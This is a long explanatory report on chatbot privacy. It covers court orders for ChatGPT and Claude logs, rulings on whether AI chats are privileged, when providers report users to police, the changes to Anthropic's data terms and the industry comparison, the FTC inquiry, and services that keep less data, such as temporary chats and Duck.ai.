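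Stein upheld her ruling on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists the protections he relied on: the reduction to 20 million chats, their de-identification, and a protective order restricting how the parties may use evidence. OpenAI had cited an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Stein found that case different because ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company. He also found no precedent requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

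These protections make public exposure unlikely, but the opposing side's lawyers and experts can still read the chats. The reasoning about voluntary disclosure also applies to nearly everything people type into a hosted chatbot, though few users who told ChatGPT about personal matters such as a divorce chose to share them with a newspaper's lawyers.

Users of other chatbots face the same risk. In a lawsuit by music publishers, Anthropic had already agreed to produce a sample of five million prompts and replies, and a judge ordered it to hand over the full set. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would collect less data and delete it sooner. The publishers suing OpenAI could demand logs from 2022 only because the company still had them.

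### Nineteen billion redactions and 88 million more chats

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, while its appeal to Stein was pending. An AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or over a thousand per conversation by Wang's estimate. She called the sample "unusable", and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026.

On 9 March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. She told the parties to agree on a way to de-identify them and "protect any users' privacy", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases. These chats predate OpenAI's filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), so they may show more copying than later ones.

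In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI had assembled the 78 million conversations by June 2023 and built tools to de-identify and search them, yet told Wang in May 2025 that it had no way to search a large set of logs. In May 2026 OpenAI told the publishers that they had been able to inspect this collection since April 2025. If so, OpenAI spent months opposing the release of chats that the publishers could already have read.

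The publishers also accuse OpenAI of ignoring the preservation order. They say it replaced more than a million chats in the sample of 20 million because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Those figures add up to about 1.7 million, but elsewhere in the same motion the publishers put the total at more than two million. Their claim that OpenAI "took no steps" to comply is hard to reconcile with the agreement they signed in October 2025, which refers to separate data tables that OpenAI had created in response to the order. OpenAI may have preserved some chats and lost others.

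The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample in its defence and to find that the logs show widespread copying. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that OpenAI did not immediately respond to their request for comment. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the parties were still waiting in early November for a ruling on the main question, whether training on the articles was lawful.

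The 78 million chats may matter more to users than the dispute over them, because OpenAI had set these copies aside for its own tests and users probably couldn't delete them.

### Chat logs in criminal cases

In October 2025, Forbes reported a case in which investigators tried to identify a suspect from his ChatGPT prompts, whereas criminal investigators usually start with a suspect and look for that person's chats. The man, who allegedly ran child-abuse sites, had told an undercover US agent about two harmless prompts, one of them about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. Investigators obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to disclose whose account the prompts came from. Forbes described it as the first known federal warrant of its kind.

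The agents had already identified the man from other things he had told them, so the chats weren't decisive. But the case shows that a provider can search by text as well as by name. A broad warrant of this type, covering everyone who typed a certain question, would include people whom nobody suspects.

Prosecutors have also used chats as evidence of what a suspect was thinking. In October 2025, federal prosecutors charged a man with starting the blaze that became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. They cited an image of a burning forest that he had asked ChatGPT to make months before the fire, and a question he had asked it about whether someone is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire. He pleaded not guilty. The image is weak evidence, since people often ask chatbots for disaster scenes. The question is stronger evidence because prosecutors say he asked it just after the fire began.

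In Missouri, police investigating damage to 17 cars at a university found a chat in which a student apparently described the vandalism to ChatGPT and asked how much trouble he was in. They read it on his phone after he agreed to a search, so the rules about what OpenAI may disclose did not apply.

OpenAI publishes half-yearly counts of government requests:

| Period | Requests for user data |
|---|---|
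| July to December 2024 | 71 |
| January to June 2025 | 146: 119 for account details, 26 for chat content and one emergency |

The total doubled in six months but remained tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users. These counts are more than a year old, and ChatGPT has grown since. They also exclude searches of phones and laptops, which may well be the more common way to obtain chat logs. One request can cover several accounts, as in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI disclosed data from 132 accounts.

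### Whether a chat can be privileged

Two protections might keep a chat about a legal problem out of court. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. The work-product rule covers material prepared for a lawsuit, such as notes on strategy.

*United States v. Heppner* (2026) tested both. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud, had hired lawyers and then used Claude on his own initiative to write reports on his possible defence. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. His lawyers argued that he had included information from them and had made the reports to discuss with his legal team.

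Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled against him in February 2026. He gave several reasons:

- Claude is not a lawyer and cannot have a lawyer's relationship with a client.
- The chats weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect them, train on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities.
- Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. Rakoff suggested that if they had, it might have counted as the lawyers' assistant.
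- Sending the reports to the lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged.
- The work-product rule did not apply, because the reports were not made by the lawyers or at their direction.

Rakoff supported the point about confidentiality by citing Stein's ruling in the Times case that users had voluntarily given their chats to OpenAI. That ruling, on whether the newspaper could inspect de-identified logs, helped prosecutors use one man's chats against him.

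The confidentiality argument is the most doubtful of these. Email providers also reserve the right to disclose messages when the law requires it, yet people don't lose privilege by emailing their lawyer through Gmail. Rakoff's other reasons would have been enough without it. His reasoning on this point also doesn't settle what would happen under a business contract that forbids training and disclosure.

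On the same day that Rakoff announced his ruling from the bench, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan ruled the opposite way in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case. The plaintiff had no lawyer and used ChatGPT to prepare her filings. Her former employer demanded records of that use, but Patti refused, treating them as work product. In his view, ChatGPT is a tool and not a person, so using it did not disclose her thoughts to the other side.

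These decisions conflict less than they seem to. Someone without a lawyer prepares their own case, and work-product protection under the federal rules for civil cases covers material prepared by a party as well as by a party's lawyer. Attorney-client privilege is also easier to lose. Telling almost any outsider can end it, whereas work product generally loses protection only if it reaches the opponent or is likely to.

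In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado decision from March 2026, the judge also protected the AI work of a plaintiff without a lawyer, but made him name the tool he had used. She barred both sides from putting confidential evidence into an AI service unless its contract prohibited the provider from training on the evidence or sharing it. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), OpenAI demanded the chats of lawyers who had tested ChatGPT before suing, and a California judge protected the prompts they had written.

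| Who wrote the prompts | Case | Protected? |
|---|---|---|
| A defendant with lawyers, acting on his own | *Heppner* | No |
| A party with no lawyer | *Warner*, *Morgan* | Yes, as work product |
| A lawyer preparing a case | *Tremblay* | Yes, as work product |

All four decisions come from trial-level judges and do not bind other courts. The safest course for someone with a lawyer is to ask that lawyer before discussing the case with a chatbot.

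### The proposal for an "AI privilege"

In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the preservation order, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege", arguing that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The historian Nils Gilman made a fuller case for the privilege in The New York Times that November. He argued that people now tell chatbots things they would once have told a therapist, and that they won't speak frankly if the record can be used against them. He would allow exceptions, such as for threats of serious harm.

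A legal privilege for AI chats could help people who can't afford a professional the most. A tenant can discuss an eviction with a lawyer in confidence, but may have to show the landlord the answers if they ask ChatGPT the same questions.

The law professor Ira Robbins opposes a legal privilege for conversations with AI in *Against an AI Privilege* (2025). Existing privileges protect relationships with professionals who owe duties to the person confiding in them. For example, a lawyer who reveals a client's secrets can lose their licence. A chatbot company has no comparable duty, and may use a person's conversations for training or to choose advertisements.

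The privilege could also be extremely broad, because people use chatbots for many purposes, including planning meals, writing code and occasionally planning crimes. Courts can normally obtain a diary or a list of web searches on the same subjects, so it isn't obvious why a question should be protected because someone typed it into ChatGPT instead of a search engine. OpenAI also has an interest in such a privilege, which might have kept 20 million of its users' chats from the publishers suing the company.

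A narrow rule covering chats in which people seek legal or medical advice would avoid much of this, though judges would have to separate those chats from the rest. The rule would only restrict what courts can use, so it wouldn't protect against a stolen login or an unsecured database.

### When the provider goes to the police

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to police. OpenAI made 75,027 such reports in the first half of 2025, about 500 times the number of government requests it received. Contact between the provider and the authorities about this type of crime is far more likely to start with the provider.

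Companies mostly use their own judgement about whether to report planned violence. In August 2025 OpenAI said that its systems send chats about harming others to human reviewers, who may alert police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy. The next month it announced an exception for teenagers in immediate danger if it could not reach their parents. Anthropic's privacy policy permits disclosure when the company decides it is necessary to protect someone's health or safety. This gives the company wide discretion, and users can learn little from the policy about when it would act.

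OpenAI's threshold for reporting users to police came under scrutiny after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which the attacker killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content. Employees had discussed calling the police, but the company decided the chats did not show a credible and imminent threat. After the shooting, it loosened the rule to let reviewers refer someone to police even if they haven't mentioned a target, a method or a time. OpenAI said it would have reported the account under the new rule.

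The case is a strong argument for reporting, because the company had found the account, read the chats and judged them serious enough for a ban. Therapists in many US states have a duty or a right to warn when a patient threatens someone. It is uncertain whether a call eight months earlier would have prevented the attack.

The main argument against a lower threshold is the number of harmless people it would catch. Suppose that 1,000 of a billion users are planning an attack. A detector finds 900 of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of everyone else, which is about 100,000 people. Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged users would then be a real attacker:

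900 / (900 + 100,000) ≈ 0.9%

Human reviewers can rule out many of the novelists and angry teenagers who get flagged, but only by reading their chats. Armed police may visit the rest, which can be dangerous for someone in a mental-health crisis. People who want help with violent thoughts may also stop mentioning them.

OpenAI has said it is developing stronger protections that would keep chats private even from its own staff. Stuckey, its security chief, wrote that only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might then reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". Automated systems would still have to examine all chats to find these cases.

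## Anthropic's 2025 terms and what providers tell users about personal data

Courts and police can demand only the chats that a provider still has. The provider's own terms, which it can change, largely determine how long it keeps chats and what else it does with them. Anthropic changed its terms in August 2025. Until then, it had not trained its models on ordinary Claude users' chats, which set it apart from its competitors, according to Heise's *Opt-out required*. Under the new terms, it trains on them unless the user declines, and it may keep copies for up to five years.

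### The choice screen

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed training on a chat only if the company had flagged it for safety review, the user had reported it, or the user had opted in. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced a setting that covers all new chats. New users choose during sign-up, and existing users saw a pop-up.

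*Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a notice by India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI), describes the window for Anthropic's 2025 terms as having a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch, labelled "Help improve Claude", that was already on. Users could postpone the decision by selecting "Not now". Anthropic moved the deadline from 28 September to 8 October, after which users had to choose before they could continue with Claude.

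Anyone who pressed "Accept" without touching the switch therefore agreed to both the new terms and training. Anthropic called this giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are accurate, but Wheeler's is a better guide to the likely result. In a 2002 experiment, Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people whether they wanted to hear about further health surveys. About 48% signed up when they had to tick a box to say yes, and about 96% when they had to tick a box to refuse.

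Claude's window was at least harder to miss than a box at the bottom of a form, and it was more visible than OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains that data sharing is on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts and that the switch is in the settings menu.

The new terms cover "new or resumed" chats and coding sessions, so they can apply to a chat that began before they took effect. Suppose someone wrote to Claude about a divorce in 2024, when Anthropic promised not to train on such chats, and returned to the same chat in 2026 with one more question. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company may use the entire related conversation, which probably includes the 2024 messages. A user who has left training on is therefore safer asking the question in a fresh chat.

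The change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including the programming tool Claude Code when used with those accounts. It did not apply to Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education, or developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API or through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

Anthropic said users' chats would help it build models that are better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate. The second reason is weaker because the old terms already let it use flagged chats for safety work, although flagged chats alone are a poor source of the harmless examples a detector needs to learn what not to flag. The safety benefit is probably real, but it doesn't explain why the setting had to be on by default, which simply yields more data.

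### Five years and 30 days

Anthropic's announcement contrasted five years of storage for people who allow training with its "existing 30-day data retention period" for those who don't. A reader could conclude that Anthropic erases the second group's chats after a month. On its help page, however, Anthropic explains that the 30 days begin when the user deletes a chat. Take a conversation about a diagnosis that someone starts on 1 November 2025:

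| What the user does | What Anthropic keeps |
|---|---|
| Declines training and deletes nothing | The chat, in the user's history, with no fixed end |
| Declines training and deletes the chat on 1 March 2026 | Nothing after 31 March |
| Allows training and deletes nothing | The chat, plus a de-identified training copy for up to five years |
| Allows training and then deletes the chat | No copy for future training, but models already trained on it stay as they are |
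| Rates a reply with the thumbs up or down button | The whole conversation for up to five years, even with training off |

These periods apply only if the company hasn't flagged the chat and has no legal duty to keep it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the 30-day period for developers starts when the company receives or generates the text, so their logs normally expire even if nobody deletes anything. Consumers who want the same result have to delete chats by hand.

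In *How do you use personal data in model training?*, Anthropic promises to detach chats from the user's ID, such as an email address, before using them. This seems hard to reconcile with the promise to leave deleted chats out of future training. To remove a particular person's chat from the training collection, Anthropic has to be able to find it there, so it must either keep some link or detach the ID late. Google doesn't have this problem because it keeps reviewed chats even after users clear their activity.

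### Anthropic's terms since July 2026

The current policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says that Claude remains free of advertising and that users still control whether their chats improve its models. However, according to the policy text recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, Anthropic uses chats from people who have opted out for this purpose if they report the material or the company flags the conversation for safety review.

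That second exception now covers more purposes. The old policy allowed Anthropic to use flagged chats to enforce its rules, including by training models for its safety team. The current one also allows their use to "advance AI safety research", which could cover much of an AI company's work. Anthropic could therefore still use a flagged chapter of a violent novel, even if the user who wrote it with Claude had turned training off.

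Two other additions concern account identifiers. Anthropic may ask people to verify their age or identity, which can involve a government ID, a photo or video, and a template of the person's face. It may also link a person's account to their employer's account if they sign up with an email address from that employer.

### The Stanford comparison of six developers

Anthropic's change brought it into line with the rest of the industry. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the terms of six American companies as they stood in May 2025, with Anthropic's entry updated before publication. The Stanford group collected 28 documents by following links from each company's main privacy policy and opening new accounts to see which notices appeared. They sorted the passages by hand into categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a colleague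 reviewed each person's work.

| | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers a clear way to opt out | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps chats indefinitely | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adapts replies to past chats | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

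The study's best-known finding is that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. For Amazon, this rests on one notice in its Nova chatbot that the company may review and keep users' interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Amazon's main privacy policy did not mention training on chats.

The documents also describe what companies reserve the right to do, often using the word "may". King and colleagues treat this wording as evidence that companies train on chats unless they expressly rule it out. Users can sensibly assume the same when deciding what to type, but the wording doesn't prove it, and no outsider can check which chats went into a model.

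In a few places the study's text and tables disagree. The text lists both Google and Meta as lacking a clear opt-out, but the table lists one for Google. According to the text, OpenAI may also train on files people upload, but a second table marks this as unspecified. If trained researchers had trouble establishing these details, ordinary users are unlikely to manage it. The researchers needed six documents to work out OpenAI's practices alone, and for nearly every company they found side pages with important details missing from the main policy. Companies usually email customers about a change to the main policy but not about a change to a help page.

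King and colleagues object most strongly to providers treating business and individual customers differently. Providers typically exclude businesses' chats from training unless the business opts in, but include individuals' chats unless the person opts out, where that option exists. The group recommends requiring opt-in for everyone and filtering out personal details before training. In May 2025, only Microsoft said it removed names, phone numbers, addresses and similar identifiers from chats before training on them. Anthropic has since said it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, and OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* mentions unspecified "steps to reduce the amount of personal information" in its training sets. Neither company gives an error rate. A filter for names would also leave in the kind of detail that let models infer country and gender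 from donated ChatGPT histories.

Some settings have changed since the study. Google's users could then have chats deleted automatically after three, 18 or 36 months, and can now also turn automatic deletion off. Parents can now manage the training setting on a teenager's linked ChatGPT account. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have kept the opt-out default.

### The notices in late 2026

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
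|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about what to type | Leave out sensitive information you wouldn't want reviewed or used | Leave out confidential information you wouldn't want a reviewer to see or Google to use | Make sure you have the right to share what you enter |
| Trains on consumer chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| What training still reaches after an opt-out | Conversations the user rates | Conversations connected with feedback | Conversations the user rates or reports, or that the company flags |
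| Human readers | Authorised staff and contractors | Trained reviewers, including contractors, for a subset of chats | Safety review of flagged chats |
| After the user deletes a chat | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Reviewed chats remain for up to three years | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions |
| Business accounts | No training by default | Separate terms | The consumer training terms don't apply |

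Under the feedback exception, pressing thumbs-down at OpenAI or Anthropic submits the whole conversation, even though it feels like a complaint about one answer. If someone with Keep Activity off sends feedback to Google, it collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. Trained teams review the material, and Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the account.

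Google also tells users that their Gemini settings don't control whether it turns their chats into anonymised data for improving its services. Reviewers may still see chats for safety reasons when Keep Activity is off. Turning it off does shorten how long Google keeps new chats with the account, from 18 months by default to 72 hours.

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a separate setting for training on a user's full working environment, and changing the ChatGPT training setting doesn't affect it. A programmer who opts out only in ChatGPT could still be sharing an entire project if the Codex setting is on.

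King and colleagues found that Meta's and Microsoft's notices differed considerably in May 2025. Microsoft offered an opt-out, did not train on uploaded files or data from signed-in users under 18, and blurred faces in images. Meta offered no clear opt-out and kept information for as long as it considered necessary. It also trained on posts, photos and captions from its social networks, but not on private messages. King and colleagues cite a Business Insider investigation in which contract workers who reviewed Meta AI chats said they routinely saw identifying details. The reporters identified at least one user from the material.

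In its early 2025 privacy policy, DeepSeek told users that it stored their prompts, files and chat history on servers in China and used them to improve its technology. South Korea's data protection authority reported in April 2025 that users could not at first opt out of training, and that DeepSeek added an opt-out during the investigation. The authority also found that the app had been sending the text of prompts to a ByteDance affiliate.

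Users of Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, face the risk that their conversations will be published. The site began as a university research project in which visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In an early notice, the researchers asked people not to upload private information and reserved the right to distribute their conversations under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. In 2023 they published a million conversations, collected from about 210,000 IP addresses between April and August, after trying to remove those with personal details. No account linked the chats to names, but anyone could download the text, and no deletion request can recall those copies. The notice was short and plain, and publication was part of the site's purpose, but a visitor who saw the site as another free way to use GPT-4 could still have missed that.

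### What a warning does

A warning such as Google's gives users accurate information while they can still act on it, but it doesn't change how the company handles their text. If someone pastes in a medical report anyway, the company stores it under the same rules as a recipe, and its reviewers may read it.

A warning can also shift responsibility from the company to the user. OpenAI relies on its terms in this way in the tracker lawsuit, and the judge in the Heppner case held Anthropic's privacy policy against the defendant. As far as anyone knows, neither company wrote its notice for that purpose, but it can still count against the many users who never saw it.

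The exceptions in a notice can matter more than the main promise. OpenAI's deletion promise has an exception "for security or legal reasons", which covers an order like the one in the New York Times case. Notices can also omit important information. Several chatbot sites disclosed trackers without explaining that a page view could reveal a prompt.

Samsung's experience in 2023 is the standard example of a warning that failed to stop confidential text. In March of that year its semiconductor division allowed staff to use ChatGPT. Within about three weeks, according to Korean press reports, employees had entered confidential material on three occasions:

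- An engineer pasted in faulty source code from an internal program and asked for a correction.
- Another submitted code for identifying defective equipment and asked for improvements.
- A third turned a recording of a meeting into text and asked ChatGPT to write the minutes.

On its help page at the time, OpenAI asked users not to share sensitive information and said it could not delete individual prompts. It trained on consumer chats by default. Samsung had also cautioned its staff. But the employees wanted ChatGPT to fix a program or write up a meeting, and it couldn't do either without the confidential text. They could follow the warnings only by not using ChatGPT for those tasks.

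Samsung first capped prompts at 1,024 bytes, or roughly 170 English words, which is enough for a question but not for most programs. In May 2023 it banned generative AI tools on company devices, telling staff that data on outside servers was hard to retrieve or delete. Secrets did leave the company, and in that sense the episode was a leak, as people often call it, but nobody has shown that a competitor or other outsider obtained the code, or that ChatGPT repeated it.

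The main change since then is that engineers have an alternative. OpenAI added a setting to turn off chat history and training in April 2023 and launched a business version that August. An engineer with a business account can now paste in the same code under a contract that excludes training by default. The provider still receives the code, and even a promise to store nothing may fail at a later step in handling the data, as the experiment with planted secrets showed.

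### Whether people read the terms

Most people don't read privacy policies. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 American adults, 56% said they frequently agree to them without reading them. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, and experiments find higher rates of skipping. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. When offered a quick way to sign up, 74% skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. A clause in the terms of service required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed it.

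The students had little at stake, and actual users may take more care with a service that will hold their medical questions. But the basic obstacle to reading privacy policies is time. King and colleagues cite a 2008 estimate that reading the policy of every website one visits would take hundreds of hours. Chatbot users now must look through several documents for each service.

Reading the terms also doesn't guarantee understanding them. For *It's a Fair Game* (2024), Zhiping Zhang and colleagues studied real ChatGPT conversations and interviewed 19 users of such chatbots. Many interviewees misunderstood how the systems handle their data, which limited the risks they could foresee. Someone who thinks a chatbot just looks up answers may not expect it to learn from a question, and so has no reason to look for a setting that controls training.

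The timing of a privacy notice seems to help more than its length. Nezhad and colleagues showed students a privacy panel just before they sent a message. The panel offered to remove a personal detail, replace it with a fake one, or make it more general, such as by reducing a date of birth to the year. The researchers deliberately left health and financial details unflagged to see whether students would protect more than the panel pointed out. Students did take some of the protective steps that followed manually. Much of the value of such a panel may come from reminding people to think about privacy.

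The students used the training opt-out more once the panel displayed it, which suggests that indifference isn't the only reason people leave the default alone. With daily use, though, people might learn to dismiss such a panel as they dismiss cookie banners.

### Whether users knowingly trade privacy for usefulness

Companies and some economists describe the arrangement as people trading their data for a useful service. The evidence supports this description for some decisions but not others.

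The idea that users knowingly trade privacy for usefulness fits best with what they choose to type. Users know that pasting in a doctor's letter gets them a better explanation than describing it vaguely. Zhang and colleagues found that people weighed privacy against usefulness and convenience, and sometimes removed details or gave up on a task. In a small study of Rescriber, a tool that finds personal information in a message before the user sends it, participants kept the details that the task needed, often in a more general form, and cut the rest.

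The exchange theory explains the training setting much less well. Someone who opts out at OpenAI or Anthropic keeps the same model, history and features. Staying in benefits future models and everyone who uses them. OpenAI's label, "Improve the model for everyone", reflects this, and King and colleagues criticise it for playing on guilt. Generosity or not knowing about the setting could explain why someone leaves it on, but self-interest can't, because they gain nothing noticeable for themselves. Google's version is closer to a real trade, because users who turn off Keep Activity also lose their saved history and several connected apps.

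For some people, the difficulty is a lack of alternatives. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Over six months, all 18 gave an initial interview, and smaller groups then kept diaries for four weeks, joined focus groups or gave a final interview. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal subjects, often without noticing.

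Participants worried about dependence and about their data, but many kept using chatbots. One had stopped therapy because of the cost. Another could not afford $200 and found even an online therapy service's reduced rate too high, while a chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month. Others did not want to burden their friends. Vecchione and colleagues call this constrained choice. Participants knew some of the risks, but their choice depended as much on the cost of a therapist as on what a chatbot offers.

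The researchers recruited only current users, so their study doesn't show how many people in the same position decided against a chatbot for privacy reasons. The participants knew in general that disclosure carried risks, which is different from knowing that a reviewer may read a chat or that a provider may store it for five years.

Older research on marketing suggests resignation as another explanation. In a 2015 survey of 1,506 American internet users, Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper found that 91% disagreed that a discount is a fair exchange for collecting information without the customer's knowledge. More than half wanted control over their data but had accepted that they had little. Resigned users will still click "Accept", so a company that counts clicks will record them as willing.

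### What the law requires, and the FTC inquiry

In Europe, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, must explain it, and must let people see their data and object to some uses. Consent requires a positive act. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box doesn't count, and a setting that is on by default probably wouldn't either. Providers avoid this problem by relying on "legitimate interest" instead, as did every company in the Stanford sample that mentioned European law. The company must then show that it needs the data for a genuine purpose and that people's rights don't outweigh that purpose.

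According to its notice, Google relies on legitimate interest when it uses typed chats to improve its models, but asks for consent before using voice recordings or Gemini Live video for the same purpose. Typed chats can be just as intimate. European law also protects data about health, religion and sexual orientation more strictly, and legitimate interest alone isn't enough to justify using it. People constantly type such information into chatbots, so a company that trains on chats has to filter it out very well or find another justification. Regulators have not settled how effective the filtering must be.

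Enforcement is difficult when a company denies that the law applies to it. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected and on what basis. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't cover it, and the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

California law gives residents the right to see, correct and delete their personal data, to stop companies from selling or sharing it, and to limit the use of sensitive information. Companies can't treat people worse for using these rights. The law doesn't forbid companies from collecting the data, but it requires them to publish a comprehensive privacy policy. King and colleagues question whether a policy complies if it leaves important facts to help pages. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so protection depends heavily on the Federal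 Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive practices.

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, in an inquiry begun that summer. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law, and it isn't known which parts of the privacy policies interest the agency.

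A deception case is easiest to make when a company breaks a specific promise, such as to delete a chat within 30 days. A vague notice is harder to challenge because it promises so little, which gives companies a reason to say only that they "may" do something. In February 2024 the FTC warned that a company could be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly changed its privacy terms to let it use existing customers' data for AI. Anthropic, by contrast, told users about its 2025 change in a pop-up and applied the new terms to old chats only if users resumed them. The change comes closest to what the FTC described when someone reopens an old chat without realising that the new terms will then cover it.

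The penalty can go beyond money and require a company to delete both the personal data it misused and the algorithms it built with that data. King and colleagues cite three earlier cases in which the FTC required this, against the photo app company Everalbum, Weight Watchers and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. For a chatbot company, a comparable order could mean withdrawing a model that was very expensive to train. As of their 2025 study, the FTC had never brought a privacy case against a large developer of language models.

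## Temporary chats, Duck.ai and other services that keep less

A user who doesn't want to depend on a company's terms can choose a service that receives or keeps less data. Temporary chats are stored for less time but are still linked to the account. A relay hides who sent the prompt, and confidential computing hides the prompt from the company running the server. A model that runs on the user's own device keeps the prompt there.

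### Temporary chats

A temporary ChatGPT chat still goes to OpenAI with the user's sign-in cookie, so it isn't anonymous. Unlike a regular chat, it can't be reopened after the user leaves it, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

OpenAI normally takes up to 30 days to erase an ordinary chat after the user deletes it, the same limit as for a temporary chat. A temporary chat therefore stays in OpenAI's storage about as long as an ordinary chat that the user deletes immediately. Its advantages are that the user doesn't have to remember to delete it and that the text isn't used for training or memory in the meantime.

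The user still has to trust OpenAI, its staff and its suppliers, and a court can order the company to keep the copy longer. The protection works best against people who get into the account later, such as a thief with the password or a partner who picks up the user's phone. It also seems to reduce tracking, since Jazlan and colleagues saw far fewer outside companies in private chats.

### Duck.ai as a relay

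DuckDuckGo's chatbot, Duck.ai, works without an account. A typed prompt travels like this:

1. The browser sends the prompt to DuckDuckGo, along with the user's IP address.
2. DuckDuckGo removes the IP address and other identifying data about the connection.
3. It forwards the prompt in its own name to the company that runs the chosen model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.
4. The reply comes back the same way, and the browser saves the chat on the user's device.

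Duck.ai's users appear to OpenAI as one very large customer. Someone who demands all the chats OpenAI holds under a particular person's name will not get that person's Duck.ai chats unless the name appears in the text.

A wrapper app such as Chat & Ask AI also hides its users from the model maker. Duck.ai differs in that DuckDuckGo promises not to store the chats. Users have to trust that promise, because their IP addresses and messages both pass through DuckDuckGo first. According to DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, the company does analyse a random sample of messages. It has the model provider sort each one into one of about 40 topics, then discards the message and keeps the topic with a few details such as the hour, the model, and the approximate country and language.

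Users must also trust the model providers, which have agreed to delete prompts immediately after replying, with some exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic may hold chats in short-term memory for up to an hour to save computing costs, and Anthropic may keep them to combat malicious use or where the law requires it. DuckDuckGo's *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service* allows providers to keep chats for up to 30 days, with exceptions for safety and legal compliance. This is hard to reconcile with immediate deletion, so a cautious user would assume 30 days unless the privacy notice for that chat gives a shorter period.

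Those terms, last updated in October 2026, also name Together AI as a provider, although the help page no longer lists it. Nobody has said whether any of the customer prompts that an outsider downloaded from Together came from Duck.ai. If some did, the outsider got the text but not the senders' network addresses, because a relay withholds them.

Safari deletes saved Duck.ai history if the user doesn't visit the site for more than seven days, but DuckDuckGo warns that some browsers keep it indefinitely. On a shared computer, Duck.ai can therefore expose more than a temporary chat would, unless the user turns off saving.

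### Confidential computing and remote attestation

A relay doesn't stop the model's host from reading the prompt. End-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp uses for messages between people, can't solve this by itself because the model has to read the prompt to answer it. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) write that existing privacy techniques either make answers worse or are several orders of magnitude slower. They propose confidential computing instead, which runs software in a sealed part of a processor so that the machine's operator can't read the data.

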